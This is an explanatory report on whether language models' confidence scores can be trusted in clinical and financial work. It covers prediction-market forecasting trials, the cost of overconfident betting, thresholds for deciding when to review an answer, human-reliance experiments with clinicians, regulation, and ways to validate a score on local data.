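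The pilot covered Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia on a single day, 15 January 2025, with 33 forecasts from six older models. GPT-4o got the direction right all nine times and had a Brier score of 0.100, about what it would get by giving the correct direction a 68% probability each time. Nine forecasts on three technology stocks, which often move together, are very little evidence. Ghosh and Devarakonda present the pilot only as a check that the scoring works.

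The paper reports that 83% of GPT-4o's morning ranges contained the return, but there were only three ranges, so the share could only have been 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

### Forecasts on prediction markets

More evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on about 3,000 questions from one such market, Polymarket, without letting them search for information. On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.183 to 0.192. Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions were no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

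The paper treats these events as unknown to the models, but it lists training cut-offs between July 2025 and January 2026 for three of the four Claude models, so those three could have learned some of the outcomes. But Opus 4.1, whose training data ended in March 2025, had the best score, so any such knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much. Only 14 of the later questions were about finance, far too few to measure calibration.

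To profit, a trader's estimate has to be closer to the true probability than the market price is, not just better than average. If a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar, a trader who correctly estimates the chance at 60% can expect only to break even before fees. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that models were better calibrated on which words companies would use in earnings calls when the models started from the market's probability. But a model whose estimates stay close to the market's gives a trader few reasons to trade.

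In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade for 57 days in early 2026. On Kalshi, a prediction market, all six lost between 16% and 31%. Losses on Polymarket, another prediction market, averaged 1.1% over a shorter period. These returns depend on stake sizes, timing and fees as well as forecasting skill, so they can't show how much of the loss came from miscalibration.

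### How overconfidence loses money on good bets

Overconfidence can turn a profitable series of bets into a ruinous one. Take a bet at even odds, where a win pays the amount staked. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for choosing a stake, says to bet the fraction of capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds this is $f = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the believed chance of winning. If the true chance is $q$, the long-run growth rate per bet is

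$$g = q\ln(1+f) + (1-q)\ln(1-f).$$

Suppose the true chance is 52%. The table shows the results for traders who follow the rule with different estimates of that chance, in a typical run of 52 wins and 48 losses.

| Believed chance | Stake, share of capital | Growth per bet | $10,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | +0.06% | $10,618 |
| 52% | 4% | +0.08% | $10,833 |
| 54% | 8% | About 0 | $9,997 |
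| 60% | 20% | −1.2% | $2,922 |
| 70% | 40% | −6.8% | $9 |

The trader who believes the chance of winning is 70% loses almost everything, even though each bet has a positive expected return, because a 40% loss after a 40% gain leaves only 84% of the original capital. Underestimating the chance by one percentage point reduces growth by a quarter, and overestimating it by two points eliminates growth.

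A two-point difference is smaller than most benchmarks can detect. Even 1,000 independent forecasts would not be enough to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 52% from one of 54%. A firm that uses a model's confidence to size its bets therefore needs either a very large sample of real forecasts or bets well below the size given by the rule.

Short trials can also reward overconfidence. After ten bets, the trader who stakes 40% has about a one-in-five chance of being ahead, and anyone who is ahead will have at least doubled their money. Something like this may have happened in Alpha Arena, a contest in autumn 2025 in which six models traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. According to AI World, Alibaba's Qwen reported the highest confidence and took the largest positions. Qwen won with a profit of $2,232 on $10,000, while Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*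 reports losses for four of the other five models. One contest is not enough to judge whether Qwen's confidence was justified.

### Which findings survive?

Accurate models aren't necessarily well calibrated, and this is the benchmark finding that carries over best. It held for the Finnish records, where the answers came from long documents instead of memory. Stated confidence was also still weak at separating right answers from wrong ones in both intensive care and radiology. Some models' tendency to repeat their mistakes carried over too.

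The direction of the error carried over less consistently. Most exam studies found that models were overconfident, but three of the five models in the Finnish table were underconfident. A hospital that lowered every score to correct for overconfidence would have made those three models' scores less reliable.

No one seems to have tested whether a correction fitted on MedQA improves confidence scores on patient records. The calibration figures for GPT-5.5 Thinking cover only risk estimates for one complication at one hospital, so they can't show how well calibrated it is on other questions about patients. In finance, it is unknown whether a system that is well calibrated on FinQA stays so when it has to find the right filing itself, or whether calibration on FinQA is related to calibration on forecasts. A firm could test the first fairly easily by having the model search the filings to answer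 questions its analysts have already answered, then comparing its confidence with its accuracy.

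## When can a clinician or an analyst act on a confidence score?

A clinician or an analyst can reasonably act on an answer without checking it if the expected loss from an error is too small to justify the time and money a check would take. To judge this, they need to know how often answers with similar scores are right on the kinds of questions they ask. They can't get this from the score alone or from a published expected calibration error (ECE).

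### Comparing the cost of a check with the cost of an error

Suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, a review costs $R$, and acting on a wrong answer costs $L$. Accepting the answer without review then costs $(1-p)L$ on average. If the reviewer always catches an error, a review costs $R$ whether the answer is right or wrong. Accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-p)L < R, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{L}.$$

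If a review costs £5 and an error costs £50, the threshold is 90%. If an error costs £500, it rises to 99%.

Applying the rule requires the real chance that the answer is right, but a user sees only the score. Suppose answers with a score of 95% are right only 77% of the time, the accuracy that Wang found for one small model's unanimous answers on FinQA. Someone who trusted the score would expect to lose £2.50 per answer and would skip the review. The real expected loss is 0.23 × £50, or £11.50, which is more than twice the cost of a review. Over 1,000 such answers, the user would save £5,000 on reviews but could expect to lose £11,500 from wrong answers.

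The cost of an error varies a lot within one workplace. A wrong answer about a drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer about which form to file, so a hospital needs a different threshold for each kind of question. Boie and colleagues also conclude that no single threshold is best everywhere, because a model that withholds more wrong answers will withhold more right ones too. (They write that lowering the threshold has this effect, but they must mean raising it.)

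Reviewers also miss errors. If a reviewer catches only a share $d$ of them, a review costs $R + (1-p)(1-d)L$ on average, and the rule becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{R}{dL}.$$

If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold in the first example falls from 90% to 80%, because a review that misses errors is worth less. For an answer with an 85% chance of being right, the average cost is £7.50 if the clinic accepts it without review, £8.75 if this reviewer checks it, and £5 if a perfect reviewer does. The clinic would gain more from better reviewing than from a lower threshold.

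### Why a low ECE isn't enough

ECE averages the calibration gap over all answers, while the threshold rule depends on the answers that staff accept, so the model with the lower ECE can be the worse choice under the rule. In this invented example, each model answers 1,000 questions. Staff accept the answers at 95% confidence and review the rest. A review costs £5 and an error costs £50.

| | Model A | Model B |
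|---|---|---|
| 500 answers at 95% confidence | 95% right | 85% right |
| 500 answers at 60% confidence | 40% right | 60% right |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Errors accepted | 25 | 75 |
| Cost of accepted errors | £1,250 | £3,750 |
| Cost of reviews | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Total cost | £3,750 | £6,250 |

Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost £5,000. Model B is more accurate overall than Model A and has half its ECE, but using Model B's scores costs more than ignoring them. Model A is badly miscalibrated only on answers that staff review anyway, so its miscalibration does no harm.

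The useful figure is therefore the accuracy of answers that score above the threshold. But this is an average, and it can be high even when answers just above the threshold are often wrong. Suppose staff accept 1,000 answers with scores of 90% or more. 800 of them score above 95% and are right 98% of the time, while the other 200 are right only 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is 94.4%, which is well above 90%. But accepting each of those 200 answers without review costs £10 on average, and reviewing each would cost £5, so raising the threshold to 95% would save £1,000.

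The cut-off score can differ from the accuracy that the rule demands. If a clinic's own tests show that answers with scores of 70% to 75% are right 93% of the time, and that answers with higher scores do at least as well, staff can accept answers with scores of 70% or more, even though the scores are underconfident.

### Ranking answers when staff time is fixed

Many organisations have a fixed number of staff hours for checking answers. They can sort the answers by score and check the lowest ones until the time runs out. This works even if the scores are not calibrated, as long as they rank answers well.

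A review budget doesn't show whether the unchecked answers are safe to use. Checking a fifth of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers found at most 45% of the errors, and about 166 of every 800 unchecked answers were still wrong. If each error costs £50, those errors would cost £8,300. Checking all 800 answers would cost £4,000, so a firm with these costs should add reviewers or stop using the model for this work. The most confident fifth of Qwen2.5's answers on an English medical exam had an error rate of about 10%, which only just meets a 90% accuracy threshold.

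Ranking by score also assumes that all errors cost about the same. Suppose an answer about a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £500, while an answer about an appointment has a 40% chance of being wrong and an error would cost £50. The expected losses are £50 and £20, so staff should check the dose first, even though it has the higher score. Ranking by expected loss requires accurate probabilities, so the scores must be calibrated.

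A threshold suits questions that come one at a time and need a quick answer. A ward doctor asking about a drug interaction, or an analyst who needs a figure before a trade, can't wait to see how the answer ranks among the day's others. A budget suits large batches in which no single error would do much harm, such as when a hospital extracts data from 2,000 old records for a research register or a firm collects figures from filings overnight. Where one missed error could seriously injure a patient, the number of reviewers on duty shouldn't determine which answers go unchecked.

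### How people respond to a displayed score

The rule also depends on people acting sensibly on the score, but often they don't see one and have to judge from the wording of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 members of the public could do this. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

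Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence, which participants couldn't see. The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly, which probably raised the models' figures. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at spotting wrong ones.

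Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that sounded sure, somewhat sure or unsure, and kept only the estimates for which the wording matched the model's confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but participants' own answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reviewer can find a better one, so low-confidence answers should go to someone with the expertise or access to the source to do so.

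*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of hedging on 404 people. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
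|---|---|---|
| AI with no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedging | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedging ("It's not clear, but") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedging raised users' accuracy by about nine points, but only to roughly the level of people who had no AI. Impersonal hedging had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so their result supports confidence scores less than it may seem to. Participants couldn't use a hedge to judge whether that answer was wrong. Those who saw first-person hedges were about as accurate on hedged answers (76%) as on the others (74%), which suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general. That helped because the system was wrong half the time. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably lead people to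 reject more right answers than wrong ones.

Calibrated scores give people information about individual answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Cabitza reports that when 184 people solved logic puzzles with an AI's help, well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. Logic puzzles are a favourable case, though, because a person who doubts the AI's answer can work it out again using only the information in the puzzle.

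### Experiments with doctors and loan officers

Doctors seem to react more to low scores than to high ones. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, breast ultrasound images with suggestions from an image classifier that was about 81% accurate. The clinicians gave lower ratings for trust and agreement, and took longer, when a suggestion came with a score below 90% than when it came without a score.

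High scores raised trust only slightly, and the rise was statistically insignificant, although it is described as substantial in the abstract. The evidence for the abstract's other claim, that high scores led to overreliance, is a drop of 1.5 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy when the score was 90% or higher. That evidence is doubtful because a drop of 8.7 points with low scores counts as insignificant in the same analysis, which would make the uncertainty about 30 times larger for low scores than for high ones. At least one of those figures is probably a misprint. All the clinicians also saw the suggestions without scores first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

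In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, high displayed confidence had little effect on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. Their average confidence was 7.82 when the classifier showed high certainty and 7.69 when it didn't. When they couldn't see its certainty, the averages were 7.54 for high-certainty cases and 7.47 for the others.

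Other signs of reliability can have a much larger effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer with its sources and judging whether each source supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

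Most of the harm came when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer in the sources, but in only 8 of the 23 where they did. This doesn't establish that the sources caused the switch, because a physician who finds a wrong answer convincing may be more likely both to adopt it and to read the source as supporting it. The physicians recorded their own answers before seeing the model's, which is a common safeguard, but this didn't prevent the problem.

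Perceived support also works like a confidence score with two levels. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians thought the sources supported its answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. A clinic with a 90% threshold could not be sure that the supported answers meet it, because there were only about 154 of them and their true accuracy could be a little below 90%. Asking three physicians to read the sources would also cost more than an ordinary review.

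Physicians can also trust a system too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong at first accepted correct advice only 10% of the time, compared with 64% in the study by Chanda and colleagues. When they were right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 86% of the time, compared with 65% in the Chanda study. Even a perfectly calibrated score would do little for doctors who ignore the system's advice.

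A wrong answer from an AI system can be more dangerous after a run of correct ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers went from 80% to 20%.

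A reviewer who checks an accurate model's answers is in a similar position, since nearly every answer is right. The share of errors the reviewer catches, $d$ in the rule above, may therefore be much lower in practice than in a test with many errors. A hospital can measure $d$ by slipping some known wrong answers into the review queue.

There is less evidence from finance. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when someone encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations. The experiment tested instructions to staff, not confidence scores. No one seems to have published a trial in which analysts saw a language model's confidence in its answers about filings.

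### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Neither article mentions calibration. Kim and colleagues read the draft of Article 14 as requiring the development and evaluation of ways to prevent overreliance, a stronger requirement than the one that became law.

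Some medical software is high-risk under the Act, and so are systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. A tool that only answers an analyst's questions about company filings normally isn't high-risk. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so organisations should check which date now applies to their system.

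A 2016 US law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration publishes guidance on how it applies the exemption. One condition is that health professionals can "independently review the basis for such recommendations". A confidence score of 95% wouldn't meet this condition by itself, because it gives a doctor no reasons to examine.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk for banks. They asked for "effective challenge" by informed people who can identify a model's limits, and for comparisons of a model's outputs with actual outcomes. When the output is a confidence score, that comparison amounts to a calibration test. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its own principles for banks in 2023.

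### Testing a score before relying on it

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless it has been validated for the task and setting. A clinic or firm can validate it on a random sample of its own staff's questions. The test should use the same model version, prompt and documents as daily work, and include any questions the model fails to answer.

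Questions about the same patient or filing aren't independent. If a firm uses some questions to choose a threshold and others to test it, all the questions about one filing should go into the same group. Wang found that splitting questions at random, so that the same filings appeared in both groups, inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

The answer key needs checking too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, the researchers inspected every answer that an automatic grader had marked wrong on 100 trivia questions. Of the 14 answers marked wrong for one model, 4 were right and another had a disputed key. Of the 12 marked wrong for the other model, 3 were right and 1 had a disputed key. Using a language model as the grader may not solve this. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 compared claims about people's lives with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted,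 but the researchers overturned 15 of those judgments.

Checking only the answers marked wrong makes a model seem better than it is, because some answers marked right will be wrong. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

The main result is the accuracy of the accepted answers, with an interval that shows how far it could be off by chance. The Wilson interval works well even when there are few errors. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ accepted answers is right, the 95% interval is

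$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

Suppose a clinic needs 90% accuracy and tests a score on questions about adults and children, with these results:

| Patients | Accepted answers | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 240 | 228 | 95% | 91% to 97% |
| Adults | 200 | 192 | 96% | 92% to 98% |
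| Children | 40 | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |

The clinic can accept answers about adults but shouldn't yet accept those about children, even though the overall result looks good and the model may turn out to be accurate enough. If 95% of the accepted answers were right, the clinic would need about 140 of them to put the whole interval above 90%. The formula treats the answers as independent, so a clinic that asks several questions about each patient needs more answers than that.

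High thresholds require much larger tests. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 accepted answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So when an error costs 100 times as much as a review, 300 accepted answers without an error are barely enough to justify skipping the review.

The clinic should repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model, since an update can change both its accuracy and its confidence. Running the old and new versions on the same questions makes a change easier to detect. Staff should also keep checking a random sample of accepted answers between updates, because reviewing only low-scoring answers would miss errors above the threshold. If accuracy above the threshold fell from 95% to 85%, a sample of 50 accepted answers would contain 7.5 errors on average, up from 2.5.
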